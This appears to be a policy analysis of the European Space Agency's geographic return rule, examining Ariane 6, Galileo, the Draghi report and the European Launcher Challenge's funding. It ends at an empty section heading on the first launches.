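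Other suppliers include OHB in Germany, Beyond Gravity in Switzerland and GKN Aerospace in Sweden.

The solid-fuel motor that Ariane 6 uses as a booster is also the first stage of Vega C, a rocket for smaller satellites whose development Italy leads. Europropulsion, a joint venture, developed the motor, according to ESA's *Ariane 6 made in France*. Sharing it gives Italy a stake in Ariane and lets the factories make more of one product. Vega gains more from this than Ariane does. Six Ariane 64 launches and three Vega C launches would need 27 motors, only three of them for Vega. Without Ariane, Vega would have to support a production line for a very large motor almost alone.

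Dividing work between countries therefore doesn't always mean doing the same work twice. But sharing the motor makes it hard to drop. In 2019 the French armed forces minister warned that giving up solid-fuel boosters on civil rockets could affect France's ballistic missiles. Italy would also lose the first stage of its own rocket, Vega C. Vega C and Ariane 6 may also compete with each other. The Cour des comptes wanted to limit the overlap between the heaviest loads Vega C could carry and the lightest ones suited to Ariane 6.

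France and Italy still help pay for each other's rockets. According to ESA's final record, in Bremen Italy provided 10% of a new fund to support Ariane 6's operation, and France provided 25% of the equivalent fund for Vega C. Each also put €16.9 million into adapting the rockets' shared motor, together covering only about half of the planned €68.5 million.

### Moving an engine to Germany

The Vinci engine is a clearer case of moving work to satisfy a contributor. ArianeGroup has assembled and tested it at Vernon, in Normandy, where French engineers have developed rocket engines for decades. Germany is building a new site at Lampoldshausen to take over this work. In November 2025, Houssin asked the French government about the move in *Avenir du site ArianeGroup de Vernon*. The industry minister, Sébastien Martin, replied that it followed from ESA's principle of geographic return. In exchange,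 production of the oxygen pumps is moving from Italy to Vernon.

The French government had earlier given a different reason. In *Transfert de la production du moteur d'Ariane 6*, Thill (2021) asked about the same move, which she said would take 40,000 hours of work away from Vernon. The government answered in April 2022 that assembling the engine in the same country as the upper stage made industrial sense. Both explanations may be true. Germany already had the upper stage, partly because of what it paid, and assembling the engine nearby could then reduce transport and coordination.

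Moving the work requires a new building and trained staff in Germany. Staff at Vernon have to learn to make the pumps, and engineers must check that the parts still meet the same standards. The French government also promised €40 million to bring the production of engine parts to Vernon and adapt its test stands. Some of that spending would have been useful anyway, since Vernon needed to prepare for a newer engine, Prometheus. Martin expected Vernon to assemble its first pumps in 2026 and Lampoldshausen its first engines in 2027, 13 years after ministers approved the rocket. ArianeGroup's French branch will remain responsible for the engine's design.

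### Ten flights and a subsidy

Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024, according to CNES's *Ariane 6*. Ariane 5 had retired a year earlier, and Russia's Soyuz rockets, Europe's backup, had been unavailable since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The delay therefore left Europe without the independent access to space that was the programme's main purpose.

Boursorama's *Ariane 6 réussit son dixième vol en déployant 36 satellites Amazon Leo* (2026) reports that all ten Ariane 6 launches have succeeded, five of them in 2026. The latest, on 24 November, carried 36 satellites for Amazon's internet network. The next, which would be the sixth of the year, is expected on 17 December, according to Parsonson's *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December* (2026).

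Some American rockets have done worse. Mediasat's *Ariane 6 Launches 36 More Amazon Leo Internet Satellites* (2026) reports that a Vulcan rocket lost 40 Amazon satellites nine days before Ariane's latest flight, and that a New Glenn rocket exploded during a ground test in May. Amazon has raised its Ariane 6 order from 18 launches to 24. Unlike ELDO's Europa, Ariane 6 has a prime contractor in charge of the whole rocket. Its record suggests that companies in many countries can build a reliable rocket when one contractor is in charge.

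Ariane 6 has not met the goal of operating without subsidies. Ministers agreed in Seville in November 2023 to support its operation with up to €340 million a year. Le Grip and Mazaury (2026) blame the need for subsidies on a fall in demand for launches to geostationary orbit and on competition from SpaceX's Falcon 9, in their report for the French National Assembly, *L’avenir du projet spatial européen après Ariane 6*. In Bremen two years later, twelve states subscribed €1,020.6 million to the support fund, enough for three years at that maximum rate.

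| Country | Subscription (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| France | 536.6 | 52.6% |
| Germany | 158.7 | 15.6% |
| Italy | 101.4 | 9.9% |
| Spain | 72.7 | 7.1% |
| Switzerland | 42.0 | 4.1% |
| Belgium | 35.8 | 3.5% |
| Six others | 73.3 | 7.2% |

France's share is more than twice the default cap of 25%, which participants can waive. The default scale would not have worked, because it would have required the other eleven states to provide at least €765 million instead of €484 million.

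Governments also pay to keep the rocket in service outside the support fund. ESA's record shows that they newly subscribed €454 million, in 2022 prices, to another programme that supports Ariane 6's operation until 2028. France is paying 60% of that. Governments were less willing to pay for improvements, and subscribed only €146 million of the €304 million planned for adapting the rocket. Ars Technica's *Europe cancels planned upgrades for Ariane 6 rocket* (2026) reported in August that high costs made the rocket's future uncertain.

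### Did dividing the work make it expensive?

It is unclear whether Ariane 6 has missed its cost target. According to European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss Blames Contractors for Ariane 6 Being Too Expensive*, ArianeGroup originally expected prices to start at around €70 million per flight, but the subsidies suggest a real cost of well over €100 million. However, de Selding reported from ESA in 2025, in *Can it be possible?*, that the rocket seemed likely to come close to its target of costing 40–50% less than Ariane 5, though it was too early to confirm.

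These reports may be compatible. The €70 million was a starting price, presumably for the smaller version. Ariane 5 could carry 10.5 tonnes towards geostationary orbit, which at €20,000 per kilogram comes to €210 million. A 40% cut would lower that to €126 million. The larger Ariane 6 could therefore cost well over €100 million per flight and still meet its target, but governments set that target before they knew how cheap SpaceX's launches would become.

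Many French officials and executives think that geographic return has made the rocket more expensive. In 2019 the armed forces minister said that it adds layers of contract management and leads to paying for skills in one country that already exist in another. Once French companies have their full share of the work, ESA may have to pay companies elsewhere to develop skills that the French ones already have. ArianeGroup and Arianespace also said that the rule raised production costs, and Le Grip and Mazaury blame it for delays as well as extra costs. The auditors recommended relaxing the rule. None of these sources estimated how much it added to costs or delays.

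A 2014 study of an earlier design for Ariane 6 concluded that using contractors from only five countries could reduce the development cost from €4 billion to about €3 billion. This was a rough forecast for a rocket that ESA never built, and it does not show how much dividing the work among countries adds to the cost of each launch today.

Suppliers' prices are another possible cause. Olivier Andriès, the head of Safran, complained that governments had imposed subcontractors on ArianeGroup, and that these companies hid behind geographic return to avoid becoming competitive. He said that seven of them had asked for increases of 50–60% in 2022, mostly citing inflation. This is the danger of a protected supplier that Zervos describes in theory. But Safran owns half of ArianeGroup and has an interest in blaming others, and the suppliers may not have received the increases they requested. Even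 if all seven had received 60%, their work would have had to make up about 71% of the original cost to raise the price of a flight from €70 million to €100 million. That is implausible because ArianeGroup does much of the work itself.

Le Grip and Mazaury also argue that the rule is unfair to France, which has 35% of Europe's space industry jobs but provides 20% of ESA's contributions. This argument is weak for Ariane 6 because France paid for more than half of the rocket, so geographic return entitled its companies to more than half of the work.

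Ariane 5 also complicates the critics' argument. ESA developed it under geographic return too, and Arianespace still led the commercial market for years, although it needed subsidies and two injections of capital. The rule may always have added to Ariane's costs, but it cannot by itself explain why Ariane became uncompetitive when it did.

### Low volume, no reuse and slow decisions

Ariane 6 flies too rarely to spread its fixed costs widely. The French government said in 2022 that an agreement with Germany would make the rocket financially viable at seven launches a year, four of them for public institutions. Arianespace is aiming for twelve a year by about 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *European rocket delivers 36 Amazon satellites as company races to challenge Starlink*. Annual support of €340 million would come to about €49 million per launch at seven launches a year and about €28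 million at twelve.

American companies have a much larger home market. The Belfer Center's *Europe's Falcon Moment* counts 179 successful American launches in 2025 and seven European ones. European governments also buy fewer launches than the American government and sometimes choose foreign rockets. The world market for commercial launches to geostationary orbit, Ariane's speciality, shrank from more than 20 orders a year to fewer than ten in the late 2010s.

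Reuse probably also matters a great deal. Le Grip and Mazaury estimate that the first stage, which SpaceX recovers, makes up 70% of a rocket's cost. If a rocket costs €100 million and its first stage can fly ten times, the cost of building that stage falls from €70 million to €7 million per flight, not counting repairs or the payload lost by carrying fuel for landing. But at seven launches a year, Europe would need less than one new first stage a year, and the armed forces minister pointed out that factories need a minimum amount of production to keep their skills. Geographic return could make the switch to reusable rockets harder, because a country whose companies build the first stage would lose most of that work.

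Some of the blame falls on how governments and companies ran the programme. The French budget minister acknowledged in 2019 that the original estimates had been too low. Philippe Baptiste, then head of CNES and now the minister responsible for space, blamed both geographic return and complicated governance in European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures*. He said ArianeGroup had received a bigger role without enough autonomy, and that too many decisions went back to ESA. French agencies and companies had complained to the Cour des comptes in 2012 about the cost of using ESA as an intermediary. Ending geographic return would not necessarily solve either problem, since ESA could still manage the contracts and member states could still vote on decisions.

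No published study appears to have separated the effect of dividing the work from the effects of these other causes. The causes also make each other worse. For example, a factory in an extra country has its own managers, buildings and test equipment, which cost much more per rocket at five launches a year than at fifty. A good estimate would compare the bids ArianeGroup accepted with the best bids it could have received without national shares, and add the cost of duplicated sites. ArianeGroup and ESA are the most likely to have that information.

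### Would the other states have paid anyway?

Le Grip and Mazaury acknowledge that France alone has too few government satellites to support a rocket like Ariane 6, and they credit geographic return with bringing many countries into a common space programme. France pays 52.6% of the Bremen support fund, and the other eleven states are providing €484 million. Sharing the work would therefore have to make that support about 90% more expensive before France could save money by paying for everything itself. This calculation leaves out both the extra jobs France would gain by doing all the work and the customers it might lose.

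Independence alone might not have persuaded its partners. Germany, Spain and Luxembourg have all used foreign rockets in the past decade, even though Germany and Spain were helping to pay for Ariane. They may have had good reasons, such as price or the lack of an available European rocket, but their choices suggest that work for their companies was an important reason they contributed. In October 2018 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland promised to give European rockets priority for their public satellites. Britain contributes nothing to the support fund.

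This defence is stronger for Germany and Italy than for the smallest contributors. According to Wikipedia, the ten smaller participants account for about 16% of the programme, or €640 million of a €4 billion budget. If limiting the work to five countries could have saved €1 billion, the larger states would have been better off without most of the others' money, though they might still have wanted those countries' launch orders and political support.

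The Cour des comptes suggested making rocket development a mandatory ESA activity. This would have reduced France's share of the cost and stopped other countries from leaving it to those that wanted the rocket most. But the French research minister replied that, under the existing rules on geographic return, the change would complicate the industrial arrangements and affect the rocket's cost. If all members paid, companies in each of them would be entitled to some of the work.

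## Galileo and the proposal to abolish geographic return

ESA has never developed a rocket like Ariane 6 without geographic return, so the effect of dropping the rule can't be observed directly. The closest comparison is Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. ESA and the EU began it together, partly under geographic return. The EU then took over the cost of building the full system and opened the contracts to competition without national shares.

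### The years under ESA's rule

In 1994 the European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed a European role in satellite navigation. By 2000 it planned a system of 30 satellites that would enter service in 2008. ESA was to supply half the money for the development phase, which included building and testing the first satellites. ESA's share came mainly from an optional programme called GalileoSat.

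Galileo's development phase began 29 months late, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009). EU governments caused the first 15 months of delay by arguing about military use and private funding. ESA's members then took another 14 months, until May 2003, to agree on how much work each country's industry would get. The delay added about €142 million to the cost. If that cost built up evenly, the dispute over industrial shares accounted for about €70 million.

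In theory, geographic return applied only to ESA's half of the budget. The auditors thought it could not be limited to that half in practice, because ESA managed the work as a single project.

The main contractor was a joint venture that Europe's leading space companies had formed in 2000. Governments had negotiated the location of its headquarters, its management structure and the division of work among its subcontractors. ESA had no alternative supplier and had to give the joint venture several contracts, many of which ran late and over budget. In its reports, ESA blamed poor management, unclear decision-making and a choice of subcontractors based on "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints" instead of cost and speed. In December 2007 ESA took over the main contractor's job. It expected the new industrial arrangements to cost €350 million and its own extra work €194 million.

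Governments also fought over Galileo outside ESA. The EU wanted private companies to pay at least two thirds of the cost of deploying the system, and in 2005 the two groups competing for this role merged. Some governments then blocked the negotiations and the technical work for months because they disagreed about who should belong to the merged group and where its headquarters and control centres should be. A mediator settled the dispute that December. The compromise included two identical control centres instead of one main centre and a backup. According to the auditors, the dispute and compromise added €103 million to the cost.

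By 2008 the development phase was five years late, and its estimated cost had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. The two delays account for at most a quarter of the increase, and only one of them involved ESA's rule. The auditors also blamed an original budget with no reserve for surprises, late security requirements, and the lack of anyone clearly in charge.

### The switch to EU money

The negotiations with private companies collapsed in early 2007. The companies could not predict what anyone would pay for Galileo when GPS signals were free, and they were reluctant to take responsibility for a system that ESA had designed. The EU decided to pay for deployment itself. In 2000 the Commission had expected the public to pay €1.8 billion of a €3.3 billion total. By 2008 the estimate was €5.6 billion, all of it public money.

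The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 683/2008* (2008) set aside €3.4 billion for 2007–2013 and made the EU the owner of the system. The Commission became the programme's manager, and ESA ran the competitions on its behalf. EU procurement rules applied, with some additions to stop a few large companies from taking everything:

- The Commission divided the main work into six packages, and no company or group could lead more than two.
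- At least 40% of the total value had to go, through competitive bidding, to subcontractors outside the groups leading any of the six packages.
- The Commission was to use two suppliers for the same work where appropriate.

The regulation also called for "balanced participation" by industry across member states, but it set no national shares. The 40% rule protected companies outside the big groups regardless of country, so in principle all the outside subcontractors could have been German. Inside GNSS's *ESA opens Galileo procurement* put the value of the six packages at €2.145 billion, so about €860 million would have to go to outside subcontractors.

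National interests still mattered. Spain had no guaranteed share of the contracts, but it secured a promise in the regulation's preamble that a centre in Madrid would join those in Germany and Italy as a full control centre by the end of 2013, provided it met the requirements.

### Who won the contracts

ESA signed the first three contracts in January 2010, as SpaceNews reported.

| Work | Main contractor | Value |
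|---|---|---|
| 14 satellites | OHB (Germany) | €566 million |
| Five launches | Arianespace (France) | €397 million |
| System support | Thales Alenia Space (France and Italy) | About €85 million |

OHB was a medium-sized company from Bremen that had never taken on such a large project. It beat a joint bid by Thales Alenia Space and Astrium, the space business of EADS (now Airbus). An OHB spokesman told Satellite News (2010) that its offer was about €100 million cheaper, which would make it roughly 15% lower. OHB could adapt a design it had used for German radar satellites, and it had an almost empty assembly hall. Under geographic return, its bid would also have had to split the work among countries in proportion to what their governments were paying.

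OHB planned to pass 70% of the contract's value to subcontractors across Europe and keep about €170 million. Its main partner, the British company Surrey Satellite Technology, supplied the satellites' navigation electronics for about 40% of the contract's value, or €226 million. Open competition had changed who led the project, but there were still few independent suppliers. Surrey and another supplier belonged to Astrium, so OHB's chief executive expected the losing bidder's group to end up with about half of the money.

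In February 2012 OHB won a €255 million order for eight more satellites. At €31.9 million each, they cost 21% less than the first batch, according to SpaceNews. Competition may have helped, since the Commission had wanted to keep rival suppliers available. But a second batch should be cheaper anyway, because the customer has already paid for most of the design work.

OHB won a third order, for another eight satellites, in 2017. ESA's *Another eight Galileo satellites for Europe* (2017) shows that OHB was by then the lead contractor for 30 of the 34 satellites ordered, with an Airbus-led group responsible for the first four. The Commission had said that it wanted two satellite suppliers in the long run, but it relied on one for all three orders from 2010 to 2017.

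### Where the money went

Nobody seems to have published a total of Galileo spending by country. The January 2010 contracts show why the main contractor's nationality is a poor guide to where the money went. By that measure, Germany won 54% of their combined value, but taking out Surrey's part reduces the German share to 32% and gives Britain 22%. Much of the remaining German money also went to subcontractors in other countries. France's 38% is too high as well, because the launches used Russian Soyuz rockets.

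ESA at least traces this kind of spending through its audits under geographic return. Under the EU's rules, a small country might struggle even to find out how much work it had received.

### More delays under the EU

Galileo began operating in 2016, eight years later than first planned, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*. The project was already about five years behind when the EU took over the funding in 2007. The 2008 regulation set 2013 as the new date for a working system, and Galileo missed that by another three years. The auditors also found that the Commission did not know how much the EU's space programmes had contributed to growth and jobs.

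Galileo therefore gives only limited support to abolishing geographic return. The open competition let in a new main contractor, apparently at a lower price. But the EU changed the funding, management and procurement rules at about the same time, and the later work was easier in one respect because companies were building many copies of one satellite. It is therefore impossible to say how much of any improvement came from dropping national shares.

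### Draghi's case

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness for the European Commission on 9 September 2024. It recommended removing geographic return. According to Eulerpool News' *The German Space Agency Warns Against Abolition of the Georeturn Principle* (2024), his two main reasons were that the rule creates unnecessary duplicate capacity and that it sends money to companies that aren't the most competitive.

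French officials had made the same complaint about duplication in Ariane 6. Even if one battery factory could supply every European satellite, ESA's projects may have to support two underused factories when two governments each want their contributions spent on a factory at home.

The second problem can arise even without duplication. Suppose the best antenna company is in a country that pays 5% of a programme's cost. Once that country's companies have 5% of the work, the main contractor has a reason to buy any further antennas elsewhere, even if they are worse or more expensive. Its government could solve this by paying more, but it may not want to pay for a satellite just because one of its companies makes good antennas.

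Draghi also blamed the rule, along with complicated decision-making and the lack of a buy-European policy, for Europe's slow response to changes in rocket technology. European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* quotes him describing the launcher industry as "in crisis". His report put the European space industry's sales at €8.3 billion in 2022, a level last seen in 2009.

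*Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez et al., 2026) reports that Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft also fell, from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023. This is weak evidence against geographic return, because ESA was already using the rule when Europe had 21%. The rule may have become more harmful as competitors became faster and cheaper, but the fall in market share alone cannot show that.

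The EU could not carry out Draghi's recommendation alone, because ESA's members would have to agree, and some of them are outside the EU.

### The replies

The European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), a research institute in Vienna, replied that geographic return brings in money that Draghi had no plan to replace. ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024) also argues that the rule increases competition within Europe and makes its supply chains more resilient by supporting companies in more countries. If all of Europe's satellite batteries came from one factory, for example, a fire there could stop every project, whereas the spare capacity that Draghi wanted to eliminate could keep projects going.

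ESPI does not think EU procurement is clearly better. It points to IRIS², the EU's planned communications network, for which only one consortium was left in the running. ESPI says governments put direct political pressure on the process, and that this led to significant delays and a higher price for taxpayers. The case is a useful contrast with OHB's victory, because rules that allow competition do not help much when only one bidder remains.

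Walther Pelzer, the head of Germany's space agency, called the proposal a devastating blow to Europe's space ambitions. He told the Financial Times that geographic return makes spaceflight attractive to countries with less developed industries, because they can build up their technology within ESA. He expected abolishing it to cut investment sharply and weaken ESA, which he thought would help those who want to disrupt European cooperation. He objected even though German companies are strong enough to do well in open competition, as OHB had done with Galileo.

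Eurospace, the industry association, accepts that geographic return fragments the industry and requires a large system of controls. It wants ESA to buy things faster and with less paperwork. But it regards the rule as a guarantee of public funding and finds it hard to imagine what could make up for losing it. Some of its members benefit from that funding, so they have an interest in keeping the rule, though they also bear the burden of working under it.

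Critics and defenders agree on more than their language suggests. ESPI and Eurospace both want reform, and ESA was already planning to let main contractors choose more of their own suppliers. The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen to the money and to smaller countries' companies.

### Would governments still pay?

Galileo cannot settle this question, because EU members pay for it through the EU's general budget and cannot cut their payments as they can with ESA's optional programmes.

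Abolishing geographic return could be worthwhile even if governments then contributed somewhat less. If geographic return makes contracts 10% more expensive, ESA could buy the same things without it for about 9% less, and if it makes them 25% more expensive, for 20% less. Members contributed €4.58 billion in 2022, so contributions could have fallen by about €420 million in the first case and €920 million in the second before ESA had to buy less, assuming for simplicity that all of the money went into contracts.

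Philippe Baptiste, then head of the French space agency, called geographic return a "poison" that causes unnecessary costs, while Pelzer predicted that investment would drop significantly without it. Both may be right, in which case the choice depends on which effect is larger, and there is still no good estimate of either.

Governments that cut their contributions might spend the money at home, where they could reserve all of it for their own companies. That would probably create more duplication than ESA's rule does. For instance, a country might build its own Earth-observation satellite instead of paying for a tenth of a better one.

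### Could EU money fill the gap?

ESPI's figures for 2022 show how much of Europe's public space money comes from national governments.

| Source and use | Amount (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National money spent by national bodies | 6,339 | 46% |
| National contributions to ESA | 4,582 | 33% |
| National contributions to Eumetsat, for weather satellites | 465 | 3% |
| EU money passed to ESA | 2,031 | 15% |
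| EU money kept by the EU | 437 | 3% |
| **Total** | **13,853** | **100%** |

National governments supplied 82% of the total. That share is central to the criticism by ESPI's director, Moeller (2024), in *Director's Perspective*. He objects that Draghi's proposal would remove ESA's way of raising national money without a plan for significant new EU funding.

The EU spent €2.47 billion on space in 2022. Replacing all national contributions to ESA would have raised that to €7.05 billion, nearly three times as much, but few people expect every government to stop paying. If contributions fell by a tenth, the EU would need another €460 million a year, an increase of 19%, which is a large sum but one it could plausibly find.

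The timing of Draghi's proposals makes the gap harder to fill. He proposed ending geographic return in the short term and creating a new EU space fund in the medium term, so governments could lose their main industrial reason for contributing before the fund existed.

Members are paying ESA €5.30 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would pay about €37 billion over the seven years of the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034. The current EU space programme has a budget of almost €15 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission satisfied with EU space programme*. Replacing members' payments to ESA and continuing the existing programme would therefore take about €52 billion, three and a half times the programme's current budget, even before inflation.

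The Commission proposed the new budget in July 2025. Des Dorides and colleagues see the proposal as a step towards a permanent European Space Fund, which they want the Commission and the European Investment Bank to run together. The fund would combine public and private capital, support young companies and help finance strategic programmes. It could replace only some of what governments now give ESA, because private investors might back a communications network that will have paying customers but are much less likely to pay for a comet probe or a climate satellite.

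EU governments would also supply most of the replacement money themselves. A finance minister who had cut a voluntary payment to ESA might be just as reluctant to pay more into the EU budget, which all member states must agree on. Britain would be outside that arrangement.

### Would small countries keep an industry?

Pelzer's argument is essentially that geographic return gives new industries time to grow. A company that has never built hardware for space will struggle to win its first contract against one with 30 years of experience. Geographic return can give the newcomer that contract, after which it may be able to compete. Teodoro Valente, the head of Italy's space agency, thought the rule important for countries that want to expand their space industries, though he was not worried about what abolishing it would do to Italian companies.

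Draghi's argument implies that some of these companies will never become competitive, because a guaranteed share of the work gives them little reason to improve. The Belfer Center makes a similar criticism about larger countries, where it says ESA's rules protect established national companies. A new company in France or Germany can also miss out on work if an older one already fills its country's share.

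OHB passed most of its Galileo contract to other companies, which offers some hope for good specialist suppliers in small countries. But the known winners of the largest pieces were in Germany, France, Italy and Britain, which all had long-established space industries. The 40% rule may have helped small companies, but not necessarily those in small countries.

A better test would take companies that won their first space contracts through geographic return and measure how much they later sold to commercial customers or won in EU competitions without national shares. Rising sales would support Pelzer's view. If most of the companies still depended on their own governments' contributions after ten or fifteen years, that would support Draghi's.

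ESA could also keep a guarantee only for countries with young space industries. Larger members would then pay for a protection they no longer had themselves. They might accept this while the amounts were small, but it would be harder to defend if companies in the protected countries began to take work from their own.

### The 2026 proposal for gradual reform

Des Dorides and colleagues wrote their report for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, after three workshops in 2025 with officials, companies and researchers. They say that geographic return helped to hold European space cooperation together and raise money for it, but that it now limits competition and keeps the industry fragmented. They recommend a gradual move towards choosing companies on merit, and suggest three measures that ESA could try during the transition:

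- setting governments' contributions after ESA has chosen the suppliers
- letting governments move contributions between programmes in the same field, as they can in telecommunications
- measuring returns across a whole field, such as Earth observation, instead of programme by programme

The last of these could solve part of the problem that Draghi identified. Suppose a country pays €10 million towards each of two Earth-observation satellites, only one of which carries radar, and the country's only space company makes excellent radar equipment. If ESA measures the return on each satellite separately, €10 million of non-radar work on the other satellite has to go to that country. If ESA measures the return on both together, the company can do €20 million of work on the radar satellite, and contracts for the other can go to the best suppliers. The country gets €20 million of work either way.

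This would help a country less if its companies are uncompetitive in the whole field. ESA would also still have to calculate and enforce national shares, and it is already slow. According to the CEPS report, ESA takes about 33 weeks on average to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA.

The report also recommends that ESA concentrate on research and development, and hand programmes such as Galileo and Copernicus to the EU's own space agency, EUSPA, once they are working. Des Dorides used to run EUSPA, which would gain responsibilities under this plan. Still, the division makes some sense, because development is where governments most want their engineers to gain experience, so national shares may do more to attract money there. Once a design is finished, the main aim is to buy more copies cheaply, and OHB's second batch of Galileo satellites suggests that the EU can do that without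 national shares.

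## The European Launcher Challenge: companies chosen before countries pay

ESA had already begun testing one of the CEPS report's ideas, setting governments' contributions after choosing suppliers. Aschbacher, the Director General, was proposing this by March 2023 and called it "fair contribution". He wanted to modify geographic return rather than abolish it. According to SpaceNews, he said the rule was "not a poison" and that members would not have pledged €17 billion in 2022 without it.

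### The 2024 expert group and what members adopted

In late 2024 ESA's members asked a group of government representatives, companies and ESA managers, known as the Tiger Team, to review its geographic return rule. The group reported to the Council on 16 and 17 December. According to European Spaceflight, the team supported the principle of geographic return but wanted ESA to apply it more simply, with fewer "return lines" and more flexible programmes built around a single large budget.

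A return line is a separate account in which ESA compares what a country has paid with the work it has received. Fewer lines would have much the same effect as the CEPS proposal to measure returns across a whole field, because a country's best company could do more of its work on one project. Larger programmes, such as exploration, have a similar effect.

ESA planned to put a revised policy to a vote at the 2025 ministerial meeting in Bremen, but it is unclear whether that vote took place. ESA lists two resolutions that ministers approved there. One set the budget for mandatory activities, and the other has the very general title "Elevating the Future of Europe through Space". In September 2026, Aschbacher was still telling companies that "de-bureaucratisation and de-fragmentation" were among the building blocks of Europe's future in space, according to ESA (2026). The general reform is therefore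 probably unfinished.

Governments already have some flexibility. Belgium, Spain and Switzerland pledged €100 million to telecommunications in Bremen without yet choosing a budget line, and Belgium, Spain and Norway did the same with €129 million for general technology. This could let them wait to see where their companies are likely to win work.

The clearest change members have adopted applies to one optional programme, the European Launcher Challenge, which supports new rocket companies. Ten states subscribed to it in Bremen.

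### How fair contribution works

Under fair contribution, a project would go through four steps:

1. ESA invites bids without fixing how much work each country must get.
2. Each bidder chooses its suppliers for their price and quality.
3. ESA selects the best bid.
4. Governments set their contributions to match the work their companies have won.

In the earlier example of a €200 million satellite, state D's only suitable company could do just €12 million of the €20 million of work due to D. Under fair contribution, each state would pay an amount that matched its companies' work, so D would pay €12 million. If the bidder did the other €8 million itself, its own state, A, would pay €98 million instead of €90 million.

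However, ESA cannot force A to pay the extra €8 million. If A refuses, another state could pay for work done in A, which would break the link between payments and contracts. The bidder could also move the work to a country willing to pay, or ESA could shrink the project. Under fair contribution, companies don't have to design their teams around national shares, but governments have more to settle after the competition.

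Timing could also be a problem, because governments make most of their pledges every three years while ESA awards contracts continually. One way to deal with this was the 1997 rule that let contributions move between 80% and 120% of the original pledge, so governments knew in advance roughly how much they might have to pay.

### The competition

Ministers agreed on the launcher challenge in Seville in November 2023, and ESA invited proposals in March 2025. Companies could enter if they built their rockets in an ESA or EU member state and launched them from European territory. Toni Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's director of space transportation, had promised that geographic return would not constrain the competition.

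ESA shortlisted five of the dozen applicants in July 2025: Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg (RFA) from Germany, MaiaSpace from France, PLD Space from Spain and Orbex from the United Kingdom. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge* (2025) lists the main criteria as how mature the technology and the business were, which public customers the company planned to serve, and whether it complied with procurement rules. Payload's *Skyrora, Latitude Push Ahead Without ELC Funding* reports that a second British company, Skyrora, and a second French one, Latitude, were among those left out.

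Component A of the programme pays for launch services, and Component B helps pay for a more powerful version of each company's rocket. According to ESA's *European Launcher Challenge*, a programme page updated in March 2026, private investors must cover at least 40% of the cost of demonstrating the upgrade. The companies must reach orbit by the end of 2027 and demonstrate their upgrades by the end of 2028. ESA traditionally designed the rockets, but in this programme it acts as a customer and leaves the design to the companies.

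Under fair contribution, as Payload describes it, ESA first chooses the best proposals, and governments then pay according to how their companies did. The launcher challenge only partly followed that order. After shortlisting the five companies, ESA discussed funding with their governments, which made their pledges in November. ESA then invited final proposals, tailoring each invitation to the money that governments had assigned to that company. Governments therefore decided how much each company could receive before ESA had finished judging the bids.

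### Who paid for whom

The launcher challenge raised €902.16 million in Bremen, about 7% more than the €845 million needed to give each of the five companies ESA's target of €169 million. The table uses ESA's final record of the pledges and the contract values it announced in August 2026.

| Company | Pledged in Bremen (€ million) | Share from home country | Contract (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
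| Isar Aerospace (Germany) | 205.65 | 86% | 197.8 |
| RFA (Germany) | 190.51 | 95% | 186.9 |
| MaiaSpace (France) | 184.20 | 97% | Unsigned in mid-November |
| PLD Space (Spain) | 169.10 | 99.9% | 158.9 |
| Orbex (United Kingdom) | 34.90 | 62% | Withdrew |
| Not assigned to a company | 117.80 | – | – |

France gave all of its €179 million to MaiaSpace, and Spain gave all of its €169 million to PLD Space. Germany gave 98% of its €363.46 million to the two German companies. Britain pledged €144 million. It assigned €21.7 million to Orbex and €10 million to RFA, which plans to launch from Scotland, and left the other €112.3 million unassigned.

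Of the money that governments assigned to a company, 93% went to one from their own country. Most of the rest went to companies with another tie to the country that paid. Norway gave €25 million to Isar, which launches from Norway, and Denmark gave €8 million to Orbex, which had facilities in Denmark. Those sums and Britain's €10 million for RFA leave €14.3 million, or 2% of the assigned money. Some of this may have come from governments whose companies supply parts, as fair contribution intends. Germany's €4.2 million for MaiaSpace is a possible example.

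Isar and RFA both signed contracts for more than €169 million, the amount some reports described as the maximum for each company.

The final evaluation seems to have had no effect on how the money was divided. Before the contracts, Norway moved another €4.8 million to Isar and Britain moved €8.4 million to RFA. With those additions, each of the three contracts equals 94.0% of what governments had assigned to that company. The other 6% probably covers ESA's own costs. A company's share depended on its sponsors, though ESA's evaluation board may still have improved the proposals or set stricter conditions.

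### Orbex and the British money

The British government invested £20 million in Orbex in January 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that British rockets would launch British satellites from British soil. By the end of the year, the government had commissioned a report on the company's finances and stopped making such promises. Orbex entered administration, a form of insolvency, in February 2026 and left the launcher challenge.

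Orbex had been counting on money from the challenge, according to SpaceNews' *Orbex trails other European Launcher Challenge companies as U.K. delays funding decision*. Britain withheld most of its pledge, which may have made Orbex's collapse more likely. But the government may also have held back because it could see that Orbex was already failing. ESA had not yet signed a contract with Orbex, so the governments that had pledged the €34.9 million could still decide what to do with it.

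After the transfer to RFA, Britain still had €103.9 million undistributed and the €21.7 million it had assigned to Orbex, together 87% of its original pledge. ESA said that Britain could give the money to another company in the challenge, move it to another ESA programme or take it back. European Spaceflight's *UK to Leave Launch to “Germany and Other Allies”* reports that the national space strategy published on 8 September did not settle the question. Under the strategy, Britain relies on Germany and other allies to provide launches from the SaxaVord spaceport in Scotland.

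Orbex is the clearest example of what happens when a government won't fund its country's shortlisted company. No other country made up for the missing British money, and Orbex received pledges worth about a fifth of ESA's target. The other four shortlisted companies each received at least the full amount.

### The first launches

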